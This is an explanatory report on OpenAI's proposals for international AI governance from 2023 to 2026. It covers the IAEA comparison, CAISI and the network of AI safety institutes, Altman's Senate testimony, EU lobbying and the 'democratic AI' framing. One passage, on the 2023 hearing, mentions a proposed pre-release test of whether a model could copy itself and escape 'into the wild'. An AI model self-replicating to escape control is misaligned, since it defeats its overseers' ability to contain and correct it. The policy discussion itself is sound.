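# OpenAI's proposals for international AI governance, from 2023 to the May 2026 Lehane briefing

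## OpenAI, the nuclear agency and the bodies that test AI models

Since 2023, leaders of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, have proposed several plans for international oversight of the most capable AI systems, and the plans are hard to reconcile. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and restrict work on superintelligence, OpenAI's term for future AI systems far more capable than human experts in most fields. In March 2025 the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked the US government for policies to ensure that American AI prevails over Chinese AI. In May 2026 he told reporters that OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States, with China as a member.

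Most of these statements come from Sam Altman and Lehane. Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief executive, has raised the subject with heads of government and the United Nations. Lehane, who worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later ran policy at Airbnb, heads OpenAI's dealings with governments. Bloomberg's story on the May 2026 briefing, which Claims Journal ran as *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), gives his title as vice president of global affairs. Four months later, he signed *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's website, as chief global affairs officer.

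### How the nuclear agency works

OpenAI's leaders cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model in 2023 and again in 2026. Governments set up the agency in 1957. It promotes the civilian use of nuclear energy and checks that civilian material does not end up in weapons. The United States was a founding member, and China joined in 1984.

The agency's checks are called safeguards, and they rest on legally binding agreements with individual states, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework*. The obligation to sign one comes mostly from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities. By May 2023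 the agency had concluded such agreements with 182 states, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. About 100 of those states also have a "small quantities protocol", which exempts countries with little or no nuclear material from some of the duties.

An inspection starts with the state's declaration of what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors visit the sites, analysts at headquarters in Vienna compare the results with the declaration and other information, and the agency draws a conclusion about that state. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* says the purpose is to give other countries credible assurance that the state is keeping its word.

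The weak point of safeguards is whatever a state leaves out of its declaration. Iraq ran a covert weapons programme despite having a safeguards agreement, and the agency uncovered it in 1991. In 1995, according to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021), the agency's Board of Governors reaffirmed that inspectors should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. Many states have since accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Where a state has no such protocol, the agency draws a narrower conclusion. For 31 such states in 2024, it concluded only that *declared* material had stayed in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

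The Board consists of 35 member states, none with a veto. It approves safeguards agreements and decides whether a country has broken one. A General Conference of all members meets once a year, and a director general runs the staff. If the Board finds a breach, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. It can also withdraw the agency's technical help and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership privileges, which requires a two-thirds majority at the Conference. The agency can do little more on its own. Sanctions and force are left to the Security Council, where the United States and China hold vetoes, or to governments acting on their own. The IAEA calls safeguards an early warning mechanism and a trigger for responses by others. Those responses sometimes fail. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance in 1993, but North Korea announced that it was leaving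 the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

All of this applies in full only to states without recognised nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association points out that the treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to have safeguards agreements, though all five have signed voluntary ones. Each government chooses which civilian facilities to offer, and the agency picks among them, but military sites are excluded. The agency also does not count or cap any country's warheads. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it policed civilian nuclear energy while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. The limits on those arsenals came from treaties between Washington and Moscow.

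This exemption is awkward for AI because it covers both the United States and China, the two countries that lead in the field. An AI agency that copied the IAEA exactly would inspect most of the world, but in those two countries it would see only what their governments chose to show.

The IAEA also publishes safety standards for reactors and radiation, which are advisory for most purposes and easily confused with its safeguards. A comparison with the agency can therefore mean quite different things. The 2023 text was about an authority that inspects, whereas in May 2026 Lehane, in Bloomberg's paraphrase, described an agency that sets global safety standards.

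### The offices that test AI models

Lehane suggested that linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with other governments' AI safety institutes could be one way to create the new body.

CAISI is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The office's page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the abbreviation CAISI remains in common use.

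CAISI's main work is testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before their public release. Companies provide the models by agreement, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can test the models' underlying capabilities. The evaluators focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. On 5 May 2026, eight days before Lehane's briefing, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A bad result leads to what the announcement calls "voluntary product improvements".

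CAISI gets access to models through agreements that companies may decline to sign, and it cannot stop a release. As of June 2026, it had no statute of its own. A House committee had just advanced a bill to put the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept to the same approach. It provides for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside would be in a position to catch errors. The order expressly disclaims any power to create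 licensing or preclearance requirements, as the law firm Alston & Bird stressed in *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. OpenAI and five other companies took a more demanding step in December 2026, when they undertook to hire outside safety auditors, but this too was by agreement with a White House task force, as Stan (2026) described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

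CAISI's mandate also includes protecting US interests, which matters for anyone who wants to build an international body around it. NIST lists assessing "adversary" AI systems among the office's duties, and CAISI has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure US dominance of international standards. These aims are ordinary for a national trade and security office but odd for the center of a global regulator, and French and South Korean officials have as much reason to notice this as Chinese officials do.

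The institutes abroad, the other half of Lehane's suggestion, already had a network. It grew out of a statement of intent from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and institutes and offices from ten founding members launched it in San Francisco that November. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described its members as "technical organisations" that advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks. They test models, develop testing methods and draft common standards. The Seoul agreement left much open, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* said that how each institute should function was "very much up to the interpretation of each".

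The network cannot compel anyone to act. One member, the European Commission, has legal powers over the makers of general-purpose models, but those powers come from the EU's AI Act, and joining the network did not extend them to anyone else. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed the same ten members at that point.

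CAISI and its foreign counterparts were linked well before Lehane proposed a link. Anything new in his proposal would have to be Chinese membership, American leadership, or some power to do more than measure AI models.

### Forms of oversight, from weakest to strongest

"Global governance" covers very different arrangements, from weak ones in which governments share test results to strong ones in which an authority can forbid a laboratory to train its next model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares bills before the US Congress in December 2026, which provide domestic examples of the stronger forms.

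| Form | What it involves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Participants exchange research, test results and reports of incidents. Nobody has to act on them. | The network of AI safety institutes |
| Common standards | Participants agree how to measure a risk or what counts as safe practice. The standard binds nobody until a law or contract adopts it. | IAEA safety standards; the voluntary guidelines CAISI helps to write |
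| Inspection | Outsiders examine sites, records or models to check that a state or company is doing what it promised. | IAEA safeguards; the draft SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Licences | A developer needs legal permission before it builds or releases a model. | The proposed MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release |
| Limits on development | An authority caps how capable models may become, how fast they improve, or the computing power that goes into them. | The yearly limit on capability growth that OpenAI's leaders floated in 2023; the SAFE AI Act, which would let CAISI require bounds on the rate of growth |

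The IAEA's powers extend only as far as the third row of the table. It verifies compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the ban on new nuclear-weapon states comes from the treaty itself, and national regulators license reactors.

The order of the rows is only a rough guide to strength, because any of these forms can be voluntary or compulsory. IAEA inspection, for example, is compulsory for Japan and voluntary for the United States. CAISI's testers examine a model closely, but only if its maker lets them, so a modest standard that is legally required may constrain a company more. A practice can also exist before a law requires it. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, six months after an executive order that disclaimed any such requirement.

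The IAEA makes its agreements with states, each of which answers for every plant on its territory, while CAISI makes its agreements with companies. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote of "efforts" above a threshold of capability or computing power, which suggests oversight of individual projects. But an international inspector could enter a company's data centre only if that country's government had agreed to it, either directly or by treaty. A proposal for oversight is incomplete unless it says who must submit to it, which is harder to settle than the form of oversight.

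### OpenAI's main statements, by date

- 22 May 2023: OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority to inspect and restrict superintelligence projects above a threshold.
- July 2024: Altman, in the Washington Post, called for a US-led coalition to keep "democratic" AI, built by America and its allies, ahead of authoritarian AI.
- March 2025: OpenAI, in a submission to the White House, asked for policies to make American AI prevail over Chinese AI.
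- November 2025: in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, the company urged the leading laboratories to agree on shared safety principles.
- 13 May 2026: Lehane said OpenAI would support a US-led global body with China as a member, as Claims Journal reported.
- 17 June 2026: G7 leaders and AI executives discussed Altman's idea of a standards forum, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).
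- 1 July 2026: Altman, in the Financial Times, proposed a US-led forum that would give rule-abiding participants access to the technology, as SiliconANGLE reported.
- 9 September 2026: Lehane called for shared international criteria for when AI development should slow or stop.
- 21 September 2026: in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the company proposed common measurements and incident reporting, with the United States in the lead.
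- 23 September 2026: Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported Altman's call for global standards.
- 30 November 2026: in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

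## The 2023 proposal: an agency that inspects and restricts superintelligence projects

On 22 May 2023 OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, an essay of about 800 words by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outdo experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They argued that the world could not simply wait for harm and then react, because such systems might pose an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival). They compared these systems to nuclear energy and synthetic biology.

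### What OpenAI's leaders proposed

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever first called for coordination among the leading developers and suggested two ways to achieve it. Major governments could set up a joint project that many of the existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how fast the capability of frontier models grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. A joint project would end much of the competition between laboratories, while a yearly limit would leave them as rivals and require somebody to measure capability well enough to detect violations. The proposal did not include a way to measure capability or a figure for the limit.

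The new organisation is the best-known part of the plan. OpenAI wrote that the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The organisation would have authority over any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, the computing power used to train and run models. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers were meeting safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and security. The list ends with "etc.", so it was not meant to be complete. But it does not include the power to halt a training run, and a yearly limit on capability would be hard to enforce without that power.

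Even so, these powers go beyond the IAEA's, and well beyond the standard-setting that Lehane described in 2026. A body that could tell a company how widely to release its product would be both an inspector and a regulator.

The authority would find the projects by tracking compute and energy use. The three men said only that tracking gave them "some hope" that the idea was workable. Under their plan, companies would first voluntarily adopt some of what the agency might one day require, individual countries would then put the rules into effect, and the international agency would come last. They set no dates for these steps and named no event that should trigger the next one, so a company could support the whole plan and stay at the voluntary stage for years.

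The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Companies and open-source projects could still build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. OpenAI's leaders considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the scheme would not have covered GPT-4, which the company had released two months earlier, or any other product it sold at the time.

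The essay also called making a superintelligence safe "an open research question", which weakens the idea of testing against safety standards. An inspector can check a reactor against engineering rules because engineers know what makes a reactor safe. Until researchers know the same about superintelligence, an inspector could check whether a developer had run certain tests and secured its models, but not whether the system was safe. The essay also said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds within which AI systems operate, and acknowledged that OpenAI did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

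### Licences, as Altman described them to the Senate

Six days before the essay appeared, Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. With registration alone, the government would know that a model exists but could not refuse permission, as it could with licensing.

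Altman was firmer at the hearing, where Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make if they were in charge. According to the rush transcript by Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also proposed a set of safety tests that a model must pass before release, including one to check whether it could copy itself and escape "into the wild". Outside experts would then audit the results. Senator Lindsey Graham remarked that a company would have an incentive to behave if it could lose its licence and its business. "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do," Altman replied, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

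IBM was not willing to go this far. Its witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and did not think a new agency was necessary. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall another time when large companies had come to the Senate and pleaded for regulation.

But Altman was asking for licences on products that did not exist yet. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how any licensing scheme could cover something so vast, he told her it was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person in all areas, and not for what current models could do. A month later, in *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the senators, Altman (2023) again backed registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models. He noted that licences are normal in air travel, power generation,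 drug manufacturing and banking. He also conceded that how to define the models that would need a licence was still an open question.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the agency rests on three premises:

1. Superintelligence could arrive within a decade and could threaten human survival.
2. Stopping everyone from building it is impractical.
3. Building it takes so much compute and energy that outsiders can find the projects.

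Altman, Brockman and Sutskever concluded from these three premises that an international authority should inspect and restrict projects above a threshold. They also relied on a fourth premise, which they didn't state, that governments would give such an authority real power and let it use that power on their own companies.

OpenAI offered a judgement about the danger but little evidence for it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, also wanted an international agency, but he guessed that AGI might be fifty years off and worried more about disinformation and unreliable chatbots. Progress since then has been much closer to OpenAI's ten-year forecast than to that guess. Fast progress does not prove that the result will be dangerous, but the case for inspection does not require proof. People inspect nuclear plants without expecting most of them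 to melt down. An inspectorate that works is worth having even if the danger is fairly unlikely, which leaves the question of whether it would work.

The claim that stopping superintelligence is impractical is harder to reconcile with the proposed agency. The essay's reasons are that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building falls every year, the number of builders is growing quickly, and superintelligence lies on the path technology is already taking. Preventing it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. The first three reasons also count against the agency. If costs keep falling and builders keep multiplying, more projects will be able to cross any fixed threshold, and some will be small enough to hide. An authority that enforced a yearly limit on capability would also have to find and stop anyone who exceeded it, which is much of what a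 ban would require.

OpenAI's leaders could reply that people have more reason to cooperate with a regulator than with a ban, because a company that may continue under supervision has more to lose by hiding than one that must close. The Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly on this principle, since states that accept inspections keep their right to civilian nuclear power. This is a good argument that regulation needs less surveillance than prohibition, but how much less depends on how many developers would rather cheat, which the essay does not estimate. OpenAI's leaders, who judged a halt to be impractical, were also running a company founded to build the technology.

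The case for such an agency is strongest on compute. At the hearing, Altman pointed to the chip supply chain and "the sort of limited number of competitive GPUs", the graphics processors that developers use to train large models. An advanced chip factory is difficult to conceal, and a large data centre uses a conspicuous amount of power. Inspectors who counted chips as they left the factory would at least know who had enough to attempt a frontier model.

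Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal what they are used for. The same data centre can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run a weather simulation, and its electricity use does not reliably show which. To find out, inspectors would need access to records of the work itself, or hardware that keeps such records in a tamper-resistant way. Companies would worry about their trade secrets and governments about their military secrets. In his written answers to the senators, Altman said that any disclosure regime must protect the information that companies hand over.

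Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where to set the threshold. Altman said that one based on compute would be the easiest to write but would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. That fits the danger better, but Altman did not mention that nobody can test a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained, whereas an authority can count chips beforehand. A workable scheme would probably use compute to decide whom to inspect and capability tests to decide what restrictions to impose. The essay's wording, a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold", allows for both.

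Durbin asked directly about the unstated premise about power. He said an American agency would have no control over what foreigners built, and asked how an international one would get authority over everybody. Marcus said the question was above his pay grade. Altman thought the United States had enough leverage, through the chip supply chain and "the power the U.S. has over these companies", to set standards that other countries "would need to collaborate with". This mechanism is more concrete than anything in the essay, but it is also different, because a body that relies on one country's control of the chips is unlikely to treat that country as it treats the others.

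Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had spent most of his career in law enforcement, doubted that legal powers would be enough. He said government regulation had five failures for every success, and he included the IAEA among the agencies that had had failures. He told the witnesses that if a new agency lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em".

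### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Altman told the senators that an international agency sounded naive but that "there is precedent", citing the IAEA. The two cases are alike in that inspectors have something physical to look for, since bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium and frontier models need very large numbers of advanced chips. The comparison is weaker in four other respects.

The most basic objection to the nuclear comparison is that software can be copied. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of material, so they can find plutonium missing if a state diverts it, but someone who steals a trained model leaves the original in place. Other people can also add to a model's abilities after its release. Marcus told the senators about AutoGPT, an open-source program that gave a language model access to the internet and the ability to write code. Outsiders built it a few weeks after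 OpenAI introduced plug-ins for ChatGPT. The best answer is that training a model remains expensive and visible, so an authority should act at that stage and insist on strong security afterwards. The essay includes security in its list of powers. But inspectors can do very little once a model has leaked, whereas they can still seal a store of plutonium if they arrive late.

Durbin set the nuclear examples aside because companies, not governments, are the leading developers of AI, whereas he said the US government had been involved in nuclear technology "from day one". The essay's sequence partly answers this objection, since countries are supposed to adopt the rules before the international agency takes over. Governments already license and inspect private airlines, banks and drug makers, and they could do the same with AI laboratories. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the plan, but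 it makes the national stage essential, because going straight from voluntary promises to an international body would leave inspectors with no legal right to enter the laboratories.

Thresholds are harder to defend. For decades the IAEA has treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a state would need to make a bomb, and that figure has lasted because the physics does not change. A compute threshold, however, can go out of date in a year or two, for the reason Altman gave Ossoff. In his written testimony, Altman asked for flexible rules, with a broad range of experts regularly updating the standards. International bodies seldom move that fast. The IAEA Board's 1995 statement on declarations came four years after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, and OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in about the same amount of time.

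The biggest problem with the comparison is that the nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, are exempt. OpenAI's 2023 proposal had no such exemption and would have covered "any effort" above the threshold. That makes it a better plan for AI than a copy of the IAEA, but the IAEA is therefore no precedent for the hardest part, which is covering those states. The arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer parallel, since some of them let each side send inspectors to the other's missile bases. Those treaties took years to negotiate and covered objects that inspectors could count.

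Altman returned to the comparison in 2026, citing the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, he argued that rival powers have found ways to govern dangerous technologies together. This is true, but in the IAEA's case the rivals mainly agreed that other countries should not get nuclear weapons. Agreeing to slow down their own most valuable technology would be a considerably larger concession.

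At the hearing, Marcus suggested a different model, an organization like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety and neutral between countries. Senator Chris Coons preferred the UN's climate panel, which gives governments a shared account of the science even when they disagree about policy. The joint government project in OpenAI's essay is closer to CERN than to the IAEA. It would avoid some of the inspection problem, since governments that build a system together need less outside inspection to know what it is. However, they would have to trust each other with the result, and the essay does not explain how they could.

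### Which countries the plan was for

The essay names no country, either as a leader or as an outsider. The joint project would belong to "major governments around the world", and the authority would be international. Taken alone, the plan seems to include China on the same terms as other countries.

Altman put much more emphasis on American leadership in his Senate testimony. He said in his opening statement that powerful AI must be developed "with democratic values in mind" and that "this means that US leadership is critical." He told Durbin that the United States should "lead here and do things first", but that an effective system would have to be global. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman's first worry was that it might slow American industry so much "that China or somebody else makes faster progress." Graham told him that a world organisation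 would never get things right without dealing with China. Altman answered that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as there were standards or controls with global effect.

On 10 June, Altman spoke by video link to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The talk was part of the Asian leg of his world tour, according to Caixin's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). He told the audience that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", according to *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, by the Bloomberg reporter Zheng. He said that China had some of the world's best AI talent, and that alignment, the problem of getting advanced systems to do what people intend, was difficult enough to call for the best minds from everywhere. He hoped that Chinese researchers would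 "make great contributions", according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*. Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Yann LeCun spoke at the same conference, so it was not unusual at the time for an American to address it.

His emphasis changed between Washington and Beijing, but his statements don't flatly contradict each other, since a person can want the United States to lead and also want Chinese scientists to help. The invitation was mostly easy to accept, because Chinese researchers can publish work on alignment and Chinese officials can help draft guidelines without China letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

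When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he warned against regulation that "slows us down", and Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. That description is fair on licensing, his main request in 2023, but less so on competition with China, since his 2023 answers already included both a call for American leadership and a fear of losing the lead. The essay, published six days after the 2023 hearing, left out both.

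### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

While Altman was touring the world's capitals and calling for global rules, the European Union was completing its AI law. On 20 June 2023, TIME published European Commission documents about OpenAI's part in that law, which Perrigo had obtained through freedom of information requests (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023).

The dispute was about the AI Act's "high risk" label, which brings strict duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and, according to the official record, worried that general-purpose systems would receive the label by default. In a seven-page White Paper sent to officials that September, the company argued that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had taken the same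 position, which places the main burden on whoever applies a model to something dangerous rather than on the company that built it.

OpenAI also had narrower requests. One proposed amendment would have treated a system as high risk if it produced text or images that a person could mistake for authentic human work. OpenAI wanted the amendment dropped and thought labelling rules would suffice. It asked for exceptions in education and employment, so that a tool for drafting job descriptions or exam questions would not count as high risk. It also wanted permission to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

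OpenAI got much of what it had asked for. The version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment on human-like content and the earlier language suggesting that general-purpose systems were inherently high risk. It placed a shorter list of duties on the makers of "foundation models", large systems trained on broad data. They had to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had supported this separate category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said, "They got what they asked for." It is difficult to say how much of the outcome was due to OpenAI, because larger companies were pushing in the same direction.

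OpenAI answered that policymakers had requested its views. It said it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the 2022 draft, and that the law had "evolved substantially" since. The company said it still supported the EU's aim of safe AI. In May, Altman had told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the law. He soon withdrew the remark and said there were no plans to leave.

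Strictly speaking, the lobbying and the essay are compatible, since a company can consistently favor light rules for current models and heavier ones for future models. The White Paper was about GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, the kind of system the essay would later exempt, and OpenAI sent it eight months before calling for an international authority. Altman also told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that smaller companies should have room to work. That at least addresses the danger of regulatory capture, which Marcus described to the senators as rules so burdensome that only big companies can meet them.

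But the position was also convenient for OpenAI, because the light rules would apply to the products it was selling and the heavy ones to products it had not yet built. OpenAI could not define the threshold at which the heavy rules would begin, and the authority that would apply them did not exist. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, read the White Paper for TIME and said that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures, but when somebody proposed making those measures the legal minimum, "they say no."

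## Democratic AI against authoritarian AI

In a Washington Post op-ed of 25 July 2024, "Who will control the future of AI?", Altman described two possible futures. In the first, the United States and its allies develop AI, spread its benefits and open access to it. In the second, authoritarian governments and movements use the technology to entrench themselves and extend their reach. "There is no third option," he wrote (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). The previous year's essay had treated superintelligence as dangerous whoever built it, but the op-ed was mainly concerned that authoritarians would build advanced AI first.

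OpenAI has divided AI into democratic and authoritarian (or "autocratic") kinds ever since. The company sometimes means how people control and use a system and sometimes which country built it, so the same system can be democratic in one sense and authoritarian in the other.

### The op-ed's four steps

Altman thought America's lead was real but "far from guaranteed". He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's plan to lead the field by 2030. If authoritarian governments got ahead, he warned, they would force companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons. He wanted a US-led global coalition to prevent this, and Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* quoted from the four steps he set out:

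1. Security: companies and the government should stop hackers from stealing training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.
2. Infrastructure: America should build far more data centres and power plants.
3. Commercial diplomacy: Washington should make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips and data may go into data centres abroad.
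4. Global norms: the world needs new institutions to agree on how to develop and deploy AI.

OpenAI was still proposing international governance in 2024, and the fourth step already contained much of what Lehane would tell reporters in 2026. Altman recalled his proposal for "something akin to" the IAEA and presented it as one possible model. He wrote that America would have to keep up a dialogue with China, as on other global problems. He also suggested linking the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were creating, and setting up a fund to help countries that kept to democratic rules expand their computing capacity.

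The proposal for an international authority became less prominent and less detailed in 2024. In 2023 it was the main proposal, with a threshold for when it would apply and a list of its powers. In the op-ed it was an example under the last of four points, and Altman did not say what such a body could inspect or forbid. He supported talking to China but left it out of the coalition he wanted to win.

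Altman's other model was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's system of addresses. The US government set it up in 1998 and kept formal oversight until 2016. ICANN is a good precedent for a body that the US starts, supervises for years and then makes independent. But its influence comes from running a directory that everybody needs, and it has never had to inspect laboratories, so it is a poor model for policing. Altman wrote that finding the right decision-making body was important, but "the bottom line" was that democratic AI had the lead because the American political system had let companies, entrepreneurs and academics build.

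Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for binding safety rules, replied the same day in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). He agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but thought they were not enough. He called the safety part of the agenda "vaporware", meaning software that a company announces but never delivers. In his view, Altman was asking for investments that would help his own business and adding vague suggestions about an international organization that might exist in the distant future. Green-Lowe wanted Congress to write the rules itself rather than leave them to a company "just caught trying to intimidate its whistleblowers".

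Most of this criticism is fair. The US government could have started on the first three steps immediately, but the fourth had no date, no powers and nobody in charge. The op-ed also did not repeat the request for licences that Altman had made to the Senate fourteen months earlier. But "vaporware" understates the value of the first step, because better security for model weights protects the public as well as OpenAI's business.

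Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", as every emerging technology industry does when it wants government support. This explains the op-ed's tone well, but self-interest doesn't make its argument wrong.

### From an op-ed to a programme

OpenAI turned the op-ed's theme into policy in January 2025, a week before Donald Trump's second inauguration. *AI in America* (2025), which OpenAI calls its Economic Blueprint, describes AI as "a race America can and must win". It also lists the values OpenAI means by democratic AI: free and fair competition; freedom for developers and users to direct their tools as they see fit, provided they follow common safety standards; and preventing governments from using AI to amass power, control their citizens or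 coerce other states.

The Blueprint makes two international proposals. One is a US-led coalition that would work toward shared safety standards. OpenAI offered it as an alternative to a "growing patchwork of state and international regulations" that might hold American companies back, so in January 2025 the coalition was partly a way to have fewer rules. The other is a "Compact for AI" among allies and partners, who would get easier access to capital and supply chains and agree on some security standards. Over time it could grow into a network that competes with China's alliances for AI infrastructure. The Blueprint also favors exporting frontier models to allies and limiting their export to adversaries. It no longer includes the earlier proposals for an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and for dialogue with China.

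OpenAI argued that an estimated $175 billion was waiting to be invested in AI projects around the world, and that if the United States did not attract the money, it would flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated this as a threat in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*. He also quoted a post in which OpenAI's head of information security called AI "the ultimate race", and asked, "Do you hear yourselves?" The sum may be right, but investors who decide against the United States can also put their money into France, India or something other than AI.

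In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI (2025) defined democratic AI as AI built and used in a way that respects "long-standing democratic principles", and gave much the same three examples as the Blueprint. The company would help a partner country build data centres on its own soil, supply its citizens with a customized ChatGPT, and put money into a national fund for start-ups. The partner would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. OpenAI aimed for ten such partnerships in the first phase and said it would coordinate them with the US government.

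OpenAI had an evident commercial interest in promoting democratic AI abroad. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that foreign expansion was one key to making the company's enormous investments pay off. Lehane said there was a window in which "a large portion of the world" could start building on democratic AI. A day after the launch, Altman told a Senate committee that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to applications such as ChatGPT, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*.

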